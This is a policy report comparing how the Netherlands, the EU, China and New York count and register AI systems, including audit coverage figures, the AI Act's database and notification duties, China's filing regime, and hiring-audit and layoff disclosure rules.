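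The Court's figures set upper limits on the register's coverage. The register covered at most 18% of the 120 systems in use, and it reached that figure only if all 22 registered systems were in use. The Court judged that 140 of the 433 systems affected citizens or businesses directly, and by the same calculation the register covered at most 16% of those. The most important group is the systems that were in use and also affected people directly. This group is smaller than either of the others, and the Court did not publish its size, so the register's coverage of it could have been a good deal higher.

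UWV's coverage depends heavily on which systems are counted. The agency had told the Court about ten systems in use, and the register included all four that served its clients. Those four made up 40% of everything UWV used, but 100% of the systems that most needed to be public. Most of the others were AI components of common software, such as Microsoft's security product Defender. By November 2024, UWV had removed three of the ten from its own list, because it had switched off AI features in office software from outside suppliers, and had added two new ones. A count like the Court's therefore goes out of date within months, at least for minor tools.

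The Court compiled its count independently of the register, by asking organisations directly which systems they had and then checking which of those were public. It relied on the organisations' answers, however, and said it had not verified whether they were correct or complete. A system that an organisation had forgotten, or did not recognise as AI, would be missing from both the count and the register. One organisation told the auditors that suppliers increasingly build AI into ordinary software, so a buyer may acquire it without knowing. Finding such systems would probably lower the 5% figure, because they are unlikely to be in the register. The agriculture ministry's count, by contrast, was too high, because most of its entries were experiments or explorations that had led to no practical steps, and the Court had counted them as current.

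Even with these faults, the Dutch figure is more useful to a parliament than the British one. Britain has a survey total and a register total, but dividing one by the other would be misleading because they cover different tools at different times. The Dutch auditors looked up each named system in the register. That gave MPs a number to question ministers about, and the ministers' answers explained which omissions were legitimate. Checking for registered AI systems that were missing from the questionnaires would also have given some indication of how much the organisations had forgotten.

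### Progress since the Court's count

The Court does not appear to have repeated its count. According to its 2024 report, government policy was to have all "impactful" AI systems in the register by the end of 2025. When MPs asked a few weeks later whether that was realistic, the state secretary referred only to high-risk systems, which ministries had promised to register by that date. Impactful algorithms are a broader group, which the Dutch defence ministry describes as those that have direct legal consequences for people or influence how the government classifies a person or group.

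The Dutch finance ministry reported in 2025 that the tax authority had no high-risk AI systems but still had 84 impactful algorithms to account for, of which it had dealt with 39. In California, where reporting depended only on the high-risk label, an agency with no high-risk systems had nothing to report. The second Dutch category reduces the incentive to choose a low label but does not remove it.

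Deadlines for the broader group varied by ministry. The climate ministry, the Ministerie van KGG, planned to publish at least one impactful algorithm by the end of 2025, if it had any, and the rest by March 2026. The Ministerie van Financiën said that the benefits agency, which handles the childcare benefit at the centre of the scandal, would register its algorithms only in 2026. Organisations under the justice and migration ministries had published just over 40% of their high-risk systems and impactful algorithms by May 2025. This percentage is closer to the figure MPs wanted than the Court's 5%, because it excludes systems that do not need an entry. But the organisations themselves counted both the published algorithms and the total, so an algorithm they overlooked would not lower the percentage.

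More promisingly, state secretary Van Marum wrote in the letter that he had asked the government's internal auditors, the Auditdienst Rijk, to test the register's quality and completeness. The data protection authority, the AP, has urged the new cabinet to invest in the register. It has also observed that smaller organisations lag behind more often because they lack the staff to both use AI and manage it.

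For its review of 2025, the Court examined iTrechter, a police system that works with profiles, and explained the results to MPs in *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2026). The police had not carried out a data protection impact assessment for the system. For about half the profiles that the auditors examined, the police had not explicitly justified the need for the personal data they used. They had supported their choice of characteristics with objective information, which reduces the risk of direct discrimination, but had taken no measures against indirect discrimination. They also could not always show that the system followed normal security practice, because some of the software was out of date. A questionnaire would probably not have revealed most of this. But auditing one system takes far more work than collecting a questionnaire answer about it, and the other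 several hundred systems remain unexamined.

### Amsterdam and Helsinki

In September 2020 Amsterdam and Helsinki each opened a public register of the AI the city used. The entries were few but readable. Amsterdam's included a system that helped find illegal holiday rentals and another that checked parked cars, while Helsinki's included a library's book recommendations and chatbots for city services. Each entry explained a system's purpose, data, human oversight and risks, and invited comments. The philosopher Luciano Floridi welcomed the two registers in *Artificial Intelligence as a Public Service* (2020) as a model others could learn from, but critics had doubts about registers before either the British or the Dutch national list was substantial.

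In *Dutch Comfort* (2021), Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen, who had studied digital welfare systems in the field, objected that the registers held a limited number of systems, chosen by the cities. A resident who reads about parking and library books may conclude that municipal AI is harmless and under control, while the systems that have done the most damage, such as those used to look for welfare fraud, get less attention. Cath and Jansen called this "ethics theater". They also argued that such a register treats the use of AI as settled and leaves only the details to discuss, when residents might prefer that the city not use a system at all. Copeland and Glaberson later made much the same criticism of California's inventory.

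The objection about selection is the stronger of the two, and it still partly applies to the national registers. British departments judge for themselves whether a tool significantly influences decisions, and Dutch ministries categorise their own algorithms. Neither country has a general legal requirement to publish, and both allow exemptions for sensitive work, including some of the policing and fraud detection that critics most want to see.

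Defenders can argue that a partial list is better than none because outsiders can check it. The Court of Audit could calculate its 5% only because a register existed, and MPs used the figure to press ministries for dates. Van Marum wrote to the Tweede Kamer that supervisors and researchers increasingly use the register, although the government designed it mainly for citizens. Cath and Jansen themselves agreed with Floridi that there was much to learn from the city registers. This argument holds only where somebody outside the organisation does the checking, however. In 2020, Amsterdam's residents could read every entry in the city's register but had no count of the systems the city had left out.

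## The European Union's database and notification duties

The British and Dutch registers are based on government policy and cover only public bodies. The European Union's AI Act makes registration a legal duty and extends it to private companies. It also requires developers to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, of their largest models, and requires companies to report serious incidents. Through these duties, European governments would learn about private uses of AI that none of the American, British or Dutch lists include. In July 2026, however, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules that define a high-risk system, and the database is now not due until the second half of 2027.

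### Registering high-risk systems

The Act treats a system as high-risk if certain regulated products, such as lifts or medical devices, depend on it for safety, or if its purpose falls within an area listed in Annex III. Only Annex III systems go into the EU database. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, lists the Annex III areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, private and public services, law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice and democratic processes.

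Article 49 of the amended AI Act, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires a provider to register itself and its system before putting the system on the market or into service. The provider first proves its identity and then fills in an online form for each system, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the database. The form covers the system's name, purpose and status, the data it uses, how it works in outline, and the EU countries where it is available. The provider also attaches the instructions for use and a declaration that the system complies with the Act.

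A public authority that uses a registered system must then find the provider's entry, register its own use, and add summaries of its assessments of the system's effects on fundamental rights and data protection. Private deployers do not have to register, so a recruitment program has one entry however many private employers use it. A labour ministry could learn from the database that the program is on sale in its country, but not which private employers use it.

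Most entries will be public. Article 71 of the AI Act requires them to be easy to navigate and machine-readable, so a researcher could download the whole public list. Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Providers omit from these entries the data the system uses, its operating logic and its instructions, and police forces that use the system omit their impact assessments, so regulators will learn less from the database about police software than the public will learn about exam software. Systems that keep water, gas, electricity or road traffic running safely go into national registers instead. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

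Providers enter the information themselves. Article 71 requires the Commission to run the database and support the people who use it, but not to check the entries. Checking them would be up to the market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce product rules.

### Notifying the largest models

A general-purpose model can serve thousands of purposes, so a register organised by purpose does not suit it. The Act instead singles out models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition, or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of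 independent scientists. It must publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

For an ordinary language model, a simple formula gives a good estimate of the computation:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and word fragments it learns from. For each token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much again, which brings the total to six operations. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore needs

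6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is 20% above the threshold. If the developer used 8 trillion tokens instead, the total would be 9.6 × 10^24, and the presumption would not apply.

Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion for each token would need just 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train on the same 10 trillion tokens. The formula also covers only the main training run, whereas the Act counts the cumulative computation used for training, so later stages could push a model over the threshold.

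An outsider would struggle to check such a figure. Anyone can count an open-weight model's parameters from its files, but the files don't show how many tokens the developer used. For a closed model, both numbers may be secret. An outsider could also estimate the figure from the developer's hardware. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and runs them at 40% of that speed. Together they would perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second and reach 1.2 × 10^25 in about 35 days. A cloud company that rented out the chips could confirm that they were busy for those 35 days, though not necessarily that they were training this model.

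The Commission is better placed because its AI Office can ask for a model's technical documentation, which must include the number of parameters. The Commission can also set rules for measuring computation so that developers' figures are comparable and verifiable. But developers write the documentation themselves, so to check it independently, officials would need to compare it with training logs, chip purchases and cloud bills.

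Companies usually announce the models they sell, so the Commission is unlikely to miss a famous one. It could more easily miss a model close to the threshold or one that a company keeps for its own staff. The two-week notification deadline can start running before training ends, since a developer usually knows in advance how much computation it will use. But Article 2 excludes research and development before a model goes on the market or into service, so a developer with a purely internal model could argue that it has nothing to notify.

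### Reporting serious incidents

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes: a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The harm must have happened, so if a nurse notices a dangerous recommendation from an AI system and ignores it, that is not a serious incident under the Act, though it is an AI incident in the ordinary sense.

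Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report an incident as soon as it has established that the system caused it, or probably did. The provider normally has 15 days at most, counted from the day it learned of the incident or, in some cases, the day the deployer did. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider may send an incomplete report first and the rest later. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. This last rule is valuable because a company can overwrite the faulty version of a program in minutes.

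Under the AI Act, providers of medical devices, and providers in sectors that already have equivalent reporting rules, have to report only breaches of fundamental rights. These breaches are probably the hardest incidents to detect. A rejected job applicant rarely knows that a program was involved, and discrimination may show up only when someone compares thousands of decisions. Article 72 helps somewhat by requiring providers to collect and analyse data on their systems' performance throughout the systems' lifetime. But in hiring, the employer holds much of that data, and the Omnibus postponed the Article 26 duty for deployers, such as employers, to tell providers about serious incidents.

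Providers normally report an incident to the authority in the country where it occurred, and that authority must immediately pass the report to the Commission. Under the Omnibus, providers of systems that the AI Office supervises report to the AI Office instead, which then informs the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. These systems include most of those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and those built into very large online platforms or search engines. If an AI hiring assistant from a developer with a representative in Ireland unlawfully screened out applicants in Poland, the AI Office would have to inform the Irish authority, but the new provision does not require it to inform the Polish one.

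Developers of models with systemic risk have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", but the Act does not set a deadline in days.

### The dispute over self-assessment

Article 6(3) exempts systems in an Annex III area from the high-risk label if they pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they only do preparatory work before a person takes over. A program that copies applicants' qualifications into a spreadsheet might be exempt, while one that ranks the applicants probably would not. The provider decides whether the exemption applies. Under the original Act, it still had to register the system, name the exemption it relied on and summarise its reasons.

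In November 2025 the Commission proposed to drop this duty. Its *Explanatory Memorandum* describes the proposal as part of a wider effort to strengthen competitiveness and lighten regulatory burdens. The argument for dropping the duty is that an exempt system is by definition not high-risk, so its provider should not have to enter it in a database of high-risk systems. The provider would still have to document its assessment, and an authority with doubts could ask to see it. Industry largely welcomed the idea, according to the IAPP's *A view from Brussels*.

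The EU's data protection authorities advised against the change in a joint opinion in January 2026. As Taylor Wessing reports, they argued that it would undermine accountability and public trust. In February, 60 civil society organisations, independent public authorities and individuals wrote to EU lawmakers to oppose it. EDRi, a digital rights network that signed the letter, warned in *AI Omnibus* (2026) that the change could turn the Act into a form of self-regulation and make risky systems harder for regulators to find. It also cited the Commission's estimate that the change would save about €100 per company.

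The critics have the better argument. An authority can ask for an assessment only if it knows that the system exists, and without registration it would have to learn of exempt systems from advertisements, complaints or accidents. The European duty requires a company to name the product it says is exempt, which gives an inspector somewhere to start, whereas California's agencies could answer "no" without naming any system. The Commission could reply that thousands of entries for trivial programs would distract inspectors, and that some customers might avoid any product they found in such a database. The €100 includes neither effect, but listing exempt systems separately in the database would reduce both.

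The legal briefing *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, both restored the duty. Parliament approved the final text by 423 votes to 57 in June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, and it took effect on 27 July. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* describes registration of these systems as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but it removes two of the nine fields on the form, so providers no longer have to summarise their reasons for claiming the exemption or list the countries where the system is available.

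The remaining fields are still useful because they must state the system's purpose and the exemption claimed. A journalist could spot a program for ranking job applicants that its provider had registered as only preparatory. The provider's reasons for claiming the exemption are missing, which matters more in less obvious cases, and only an authority can demand the full assessment. Removing the country field is harder to justify, since it saved companies very little work. A Portuguese inspector will no longer be able to pick out the exempt systems on sale in Portugal. For exempt systems in policing and migration, even the secure section doesn't record which exemption the provider claimed, so the inspector would have to ask about each one.

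### What applies in December 2026

| Duty | Start date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission of models above 10^25 FLOP | 2 August 2025 | In force |
| Report serious incidents involving models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | In force |
| Register Annex III systems | 2 August 2026, on one reading | No database, and the definition of high-risk does not yet apply |
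| Report serious incidents involving high-risk systems | 2 August 2026, on one reading | The definition of high-risk does not yet apply |

The last two rows are uncertain because of how lawmakers drafted the postponement. The Omnibus postponed the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. The registration duty is in the fifth section of that chapter and the incident duty is in a different chapter, so neither was postponed. Henning (2026) pointed out in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* that companies might therefore still have had to register by 2 August 2026, although the Commission would not set up the database until the second half of 2027. The Commission has published answers to common questions about registering, but a company that wanted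 to comply early would have nowhere official to send its form.

The postponed sections also contain the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. A company could hardly break a duty about high-risk systems before any system legally counts as one, so both duties are probably dormant. Whether they are dormant matters more for incident reporting, because a company can report a death by e-mail without any database. A national authority could invite voluntary reports in the meantime, although the Omnibus gives delays in setting up these authorities as one reason for the postponement.

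The delay also affects which systems the database will contain. Under Article 111, the Act does not apply to a high-risk system already on the market before the new date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that if a single unit was lawfully on the market in time, the company can keep selling the same model with no additional obligations. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore gain customers for years without ever appearing in the database. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but private employers' tools have no such deadline.

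Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned in Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that this gives companies a reason to launch early, especially with the riskiest systems, which carry the most obligations. Frequent updates may limit the problem, since a significant redesign ends the exemption, but the provider will usually be the first to judge what counts as significant. There is a good case for sparing old systems from new design requirements, because rebuilding a product is expensive and the technical standards were late, but a much weaker case for sparing them from registration. Lawmakers could have required owners of old systems only to fill in the form, which would have given governments a far more complete list at little cost.

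### Measuring coverage

Nobody has an independent count of the Annex III systems in use. Once the database opens, surveyors could apply the Dutch Court of Audit's method to a random sample of employers, schools, banks and public bodies. Widely used products would appear in more answers than rarely used ones, so the survey would measure the share of uses that involve a registered product better than the share of products that are registered.

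A provider may have lawfully left a product out of the database because it was on sale before December 2027. The registration form does not ask when a system first went on the market, so surveyors would have to ask vendors about launch dates and major redesigns. Without this information, they could not tell whether a low figure reflected widespread evasion or the Act's exemption for older systems.

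Authorities would need a different sample to check providers' self-assessments. They could pick exempt systems at random from the database, request the full assessments and have someone independent of the provider classify each system again. If the reviewer classified 30 out of 100 as high-risk, the Commission would know that many high-risk systems were being exempted. The AI Office can order companies to give it access to the systems it supervises and explain how they work. It can also inspect the companies' premises and fine them for misleading answers.

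Officials could compare the Commission's list of models with developers' announcements, open-weight releases and outside estimates of training computation. None of these would reveal a model that a company had never announced. To find one, officials would need data on who is using large numbers of chips. Authorities could check incident reports against court judgments, discrimination complaints, insurance claims and news stories. If the courts in one country found 50 serious harms from high-risk systems in a year and its authority had received reports of only five of them, providers would have failed to report at least some of the other 45, unless the systems were exempt or another reporting law covered the incidents.

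## China's compulsory filing of algorithms and AI services

Since 2022, China has had a compulsory registry that covers private companies, while the European Union's database is not due until late 2027. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), runs two systems. The first collects descriptions of algorithms that recommend or generate content. The second, which dates from 2023, covers generative AI services such as chatbots, which officials test before a company may offer them to the public.

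Both systems apply to services with "public opinion properties" or the capacity for "social mobilization", meaning roughly that they could influence what many people think or prompt them to act together. The wording is vague, but the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise reports in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* that regulators generally apply it to any generative AI that the public can use. In 2024, Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers with direct experience of the process.

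### The algorithm filing

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022, created the first filing system. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a lawyers' guide to the country's AI rules, lists five kinds of algorithm that the rules cover: those that generate content, personalise what a user sees, rank items, filter search results or make scheduling decisions. In January 2023, further rules extended the filing duty to "deep synthesis", meaning AI-generated text, images, sound and video. Under those rules, both companies that serve the public and companies that supply the technology to other firms must file.

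A provider must file within ten working days after launch. It gives its name, the form of the service, the field of use, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and the text it proposes to publish. The regulator may therefore first hear of a service when people are already using it. The rules also require a security assessment, but Bit Wise's sources described this filing as relatively easy and largely a formality.

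The regulator receives much more than it publishes. In *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, Sheehan and Du (2022) used screenshots in the filing system's user manual to work out what companies submit. A company has to name every dataset it used to train the algorithm, whether open-source or its own, and give the source of each. It also states whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information, and uploads its security self-assessment as a PDF. Sheehan and Du found that the government apparently did not get access to the code, although some observers had assumed it did.

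Sheehan and Du also doubted whether the CAC had enough technical staff to understand what it received. At one meeting, employees of ByteDance, which owns the video app Douyin, reportedly had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to officials. Still, Sheehan and Du thought that even a bare outline of the country's influential algorithms would show officials what to ask for next.

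### Clearance for generative AI

The 2023 rules on generative AI repeat the earlier duties almost word for word and refer companies to the same algorithm filing. In practice, regulators added a second, much harder procedure. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe the result as "dual filing", in which a generative product needs an algorithm filing with the central CAC and a generative AI filing with its provincial office. A product with no generative functions needs only the algorithm filing.

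For the generative AI filing, the company submits its security self-assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also creates accounts for officials to test the model before launch. If they dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again, sometimes over several rounds. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had contracted out this testing, but did not say to whom. No official document explains what the testers ask. Every insider Bit Wise spoke to expected content control to take priority, and the rules require a chatbot's output to represent "core socialist values".

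Scholars disagree about whether this filing amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang, quoted in Bit Wise, reported that lawyers had seen many firms only have to register their security assessments with a local office. Matt Sheehan wrote that officials withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security. The evidence in Bit Wise supports Sheehan's account for services open to the public. No company formally fails, but one whose model keeps giving unwelcome answers can spend a long time revising it, and the service can be kept offline until the regulator is satisfied.

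Operators of apps that use a model somebody else has already filed follow a lighter procedure, registering with a local office of the CAC. According to *China's AI Landscape*, in which Qian analysed more than 6,000 published records, even this usually takes two or three months, while a newly developed model takes two to five.

On 9 November 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China replaced its algorithm-filing website with a single site for algorithms, deep synthesis, generative AI and blockchain services, where the public can also look up filings. The announcement, *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026), does not mention any change to who must file or what they must submit.

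### What a public entry contains

The public version of an early algorithm filing was usually a single page with six short answers. Weibo, a social network, filed one for "hot search", its list of trending topics. The entry describes a calculation that amounts to

score = (search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction rate coefficient.

A topic therefore rises when people search for it, discuss it or pass it on, and the coefficient presumably raises the score of topics that users engage with more. Sheehan and Du point out that somebody who knew nothing about the algorithm could have guessed this. To check a ranking, an outsider would need to know how and over what period Weibo measures each kind of popularity, and how it sets the coefficient. An outsider also could not tell from the formula whether staff had removed a topic by hand.

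Entries for generative tools are no more informative. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* compiled the deep-synthesis and generative AI lists up to April 2025, with everything the CAC had released about each tool. Each entry gave a filing number, an approval date, the names of the tool and its owner, the province, whether the tool was for businesses or consumers, and in some cases a brief description and the app that contained it. The filing number for a maths model from the education company TAL, for example, combines a place, a name and a date: Beijing-MathGPT-20231016. The CAC had released no information about training data, test results or known faults.

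### What the totals count

By 31 October 2026, companies had completed filings for 1,245 generative AI services, and local offices had registered another 955 apps or functions that use a filed model, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's 20 November announcement, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). At the end of 2025 the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). In ten months, filed services had grown by two thirds, and registered apps and functions had more than doubled.

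The announcement gives no total for the algorithm filing, so the best figures come from researchers. Trivium China counted 3,234 deep-synthesis records in April 2025. Qian's 6,000 records, which run to November 2025, cover both deep synthesis and generative AI services. Neither count includes recommendation algorithms.

One system can have several entries. Baidu filed its ERNIE model once as a service provider, for its consumer app and website, and again as technical support, for the products it sells to businesses. Alibaba's logistics, food-delivery and office-software businesses have each filed their own tools, and companies affiliated with the group had 66 entries by April 2025. DeepSeek, whose model had surprised the industry that January, had three. Filers described 971 of the 3,739 entries in Trivium's data as "large models". Trivium suspects that most of these are lightly adapted copies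 of a few well-known models, but the public records had no field for the underlying model.

Several systems can also share one entry, because companies rarely file again when they update a model. Qian found that DeepSeek's V3 and R1, released as separate models, both come under the entry "DeepSeek". In September and October 2026, the CAC added 133 generative AI services to the list, which already had more than a thousand, but recorded a change to only one existing filing. This suggests that companies still rarely refile. The public list therefore doesn't show which model DeepSeek's service is running. Officials may know more, since Bit Wise found signs that they stay in contact with companies after launch.

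Local governments also pay companies to file. Dozens of cities offer 500,000 to 5 million yuan (about $71,500 to $715,000) per filing, and Shanghai's Xuhui District raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. The payments should improve coverage, but they also give companies a reason to file trivial services and to file wherever the reward is highest. Five provinces account for more than 80% of the models and apps in the generative AI list, and Qian warns against treating such figures as a measure of innovation.

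### What falls outside

The CAC wants to know about AI that could affect public discussion, so its filings omit much other AI. Qian lists companies' internal tools, military research, services offered only abroad and software built for a single business customer among the omissions. An employer's own program for ranking job applicants would not appear, although the EU intends to register this kind of system. It is unclear whether software sold to several businesses must be filed. Trivium's data include 1,104 tools for business use, and insiders told Bit Wise that officials interpret the scope fairly broadly.

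Government bodies have to file the services they offer to the public. Organisations with ties to the state held about 22% of the entries in April 2025, and Qian found medical assistants from public hospitals and customer-service chatbots from state-controlled banks. A program that only officials use would be an internal tool and exempt from filing, so the registry is not a complete inventory of the government's own AI.

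A company that offers the public a service built on a downloaded open-weight model must file with the CAC, whether or not it has adapted the model. If it runs the same model only for its own staff, neither system records that use. Chinese developers have released many of the world's most widely used open-weight models, so this omission could be large, but its size can't be estimated from the filings.

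### Enforcement and unfiled services

Companies that do not file face removal from Chinese app stores, according to Digital Watch's *487 new AI algorithms from Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent approved in China*. An app that is already online must show, prominently or on its product page, which model it uses and the model's filing or registration number, so a user, a rival or an app store can spot a missing number without technical knowledge. Foreign companies must file too. Apple's AI features for phones were among seven on-device services that completed the process in July 2026, according to 网信北京's *关于发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026).

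Some companies have launched services without meeting the requirements. In September 2025 the CAC published ten typical enforcement cases on network security, personal data and AI. One concerned the security assessment for deep-synthesis services, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China published typical network security cases*.

A later campaign suggests that many more products are outside the lists. In July 2026 the CAC announced that, in the campaign's first phase, officials had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules and removed over 6 million items of illegal information, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). The product total does not separate unfiled products from filed ones that broke other rules, but it is more than twice the number of records Qian had found the previous November. The lists have grown since then, and one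 filing may cover several small apps, but it seems unlikely that all 14,000 products were on them. Some may have had no duty to file.

The only independent estimate of coverage is rough and dates from May 2024, when the technology news outlet 36kr counted 305 models in China, of which about 45%, or roughly 137, had completed the filing process. Bit Wise notes that 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions, which may not have intended to offer them to the public. If none of those 60 had filed, the share among the other 245 was about 56%. The models that had not completed the process may have been awaiting clearance, in private use or unlawfully on the market, and 36kr's figure does not distinguish between these cases.

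Researchers could now do better by drawing a random sample of AI apps from Chinese app stores, noting whether each displays a number, and looking the number up. This would miss websites and apps distributed in other ways, but it would show how well the stores enforce the rule.

### Accuracy and the purpose of the registry

Chinese officials have used the generative AI services they admit to the list, which is a more independent check than the American, British and Dutch lists routinely receive. The EU has not required such a check for its database. The check's value as evidence depends on what the officials were testing for. Convergence Analysis, a research group, judged the registry to be primarily a tool for aligning algorithms with the Communist Party's political and social agenda. If so, passing the test would mainly show that a medical chatbot avoids forbidden subjects, and its advice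 to patients could still be poor.

Outsiders can try a service themselves, but they can check only the simplest facts in its entry, such as whether the service exists and who runs it. They cannot see the self-assessments, the list of datasets or the test results. The CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders do not know how many services officials have held back or why. Sheehan and Du observe that the public has no part in judging whether an algorithm is biased, since the government decides what counts as a risk.

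Another government could copy China's filing system without the censorship. Hadfield and colleagues proposed a similar registry in 2023, with confidential descriptions of models and a ban on unregistered ones. Requiring services to display a filing number, and app stores to check it, would work for any kind of rule. Testing every service before launch is harder to copy. One lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was struggling with the volume of filings and considering a full review only for high-risk models. The CAC had cleared 190 models by August 2024, and it cleared 133 in September and October 2026 alone.

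## Company use of AI in the United States: disclosure duties and official surveys

The United States has no national registry like China's for the AI that private companies offer to the public. Its governments learn about company use mainly from narrow disclosure duties, some of them state or local, and from surveys of a sample of firms. New York has two such duties, one for hiring software and one for mass layoffs, and both have been in force long enough for outsiders to judge the results.

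### Bias audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, covers software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates for a job or promotion. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that an employer may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. Employers post the audits on their own websites and do not have to file them with the city, so the city has no complete list.

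The main result of an audit is the "impact ratio". *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) defines it as the rate at which the tool selects people of one race or gender, divided by the rate for the group with the highest rate. If a tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Unlike the federal inventories, the law requires a test result. But the city's rules let auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect, so two audits may not be comparable.

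For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked whether 391 employers had posted audits and notices to candidates. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13.

The others may not have broken the law. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions reached in other ways. An employer that treats the score as one consideration among several can decide that the law does not apply, and does not have to tell anyone. An employer with no audit on its website may use no such software, use it in a way the law does not cover, or be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues called this situation "null compliance".

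The 18 audits could reflect high or low compliance, depending on how many of the 391 employers used a tool that the law covers. If 5% used one, about 20 employers should have posted an audit, and nearly all of them did. If 20% used one, about 78 should have, and fewer than a quarter did.

The published audits are also a poor guide to hiring software in general. Nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may well be fair, but an employer whose audit goes badly has a strong reason to reconsider whether the law covers it and so whether it must publish the results.

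The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, has done little better than the students. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). One company can account for several instances, and they are only "potential" because an outsider can rarely prove that the law applies. Still, the gap is so wide that much of it is probably due to how carefully each side looked. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller criticised the department for inaccurate compliance reviews and its handling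 of complaints.

Better handling of complaints would have a limited effect. The department had particular trouble finding breaches when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted on the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Candidates in those cases often do not know that software screened them, so they have no reason to complain.

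The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, which encourage the department to look for breaches itself. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has promised to improve enforcement. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees. With these steps, employers can still decide privately that the law does not apply to them. A rule like the EU's, under which companies must register even the systems they consider exempt, would give the city's inspectors a list of employers to question.

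### The layoff form

New York State added a question about AI to a form that employers already had to file. *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025) explains that private businesses with 50 or more full-time employees in the state must give notice before a mass layoff. Since March 2025, the notice form has asked whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Employers that answer yes must name the technology.

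A little over a year later, more than 160 companies had filed notices and none had ticked the box, according to the National Law Review. If automation had contributed to layoffs at one in fifty of these companies and all had answered truthfully, about three would be expected to have ticked the box, and the chance of none doing so would have been about 4%. So either automation played a part in very few of these layoffs, or companies did not report it.

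Companies have reasons not to tick the AI box on New York's layoff notices. Sarah Rodehorst, who runs a firm that helps employers manage layoffs, told Bloomberg that attributing job losses to AI carried "real reputational risk" (Onwards HR, *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI*, 2025). The question is also hard to answer. A company may cut 200 jobs because sales have fallen, knowing that its new AI software will let the remaining staff cope. An honest manager could answer either way, and a lawyer would probably advise leaving the box empty.

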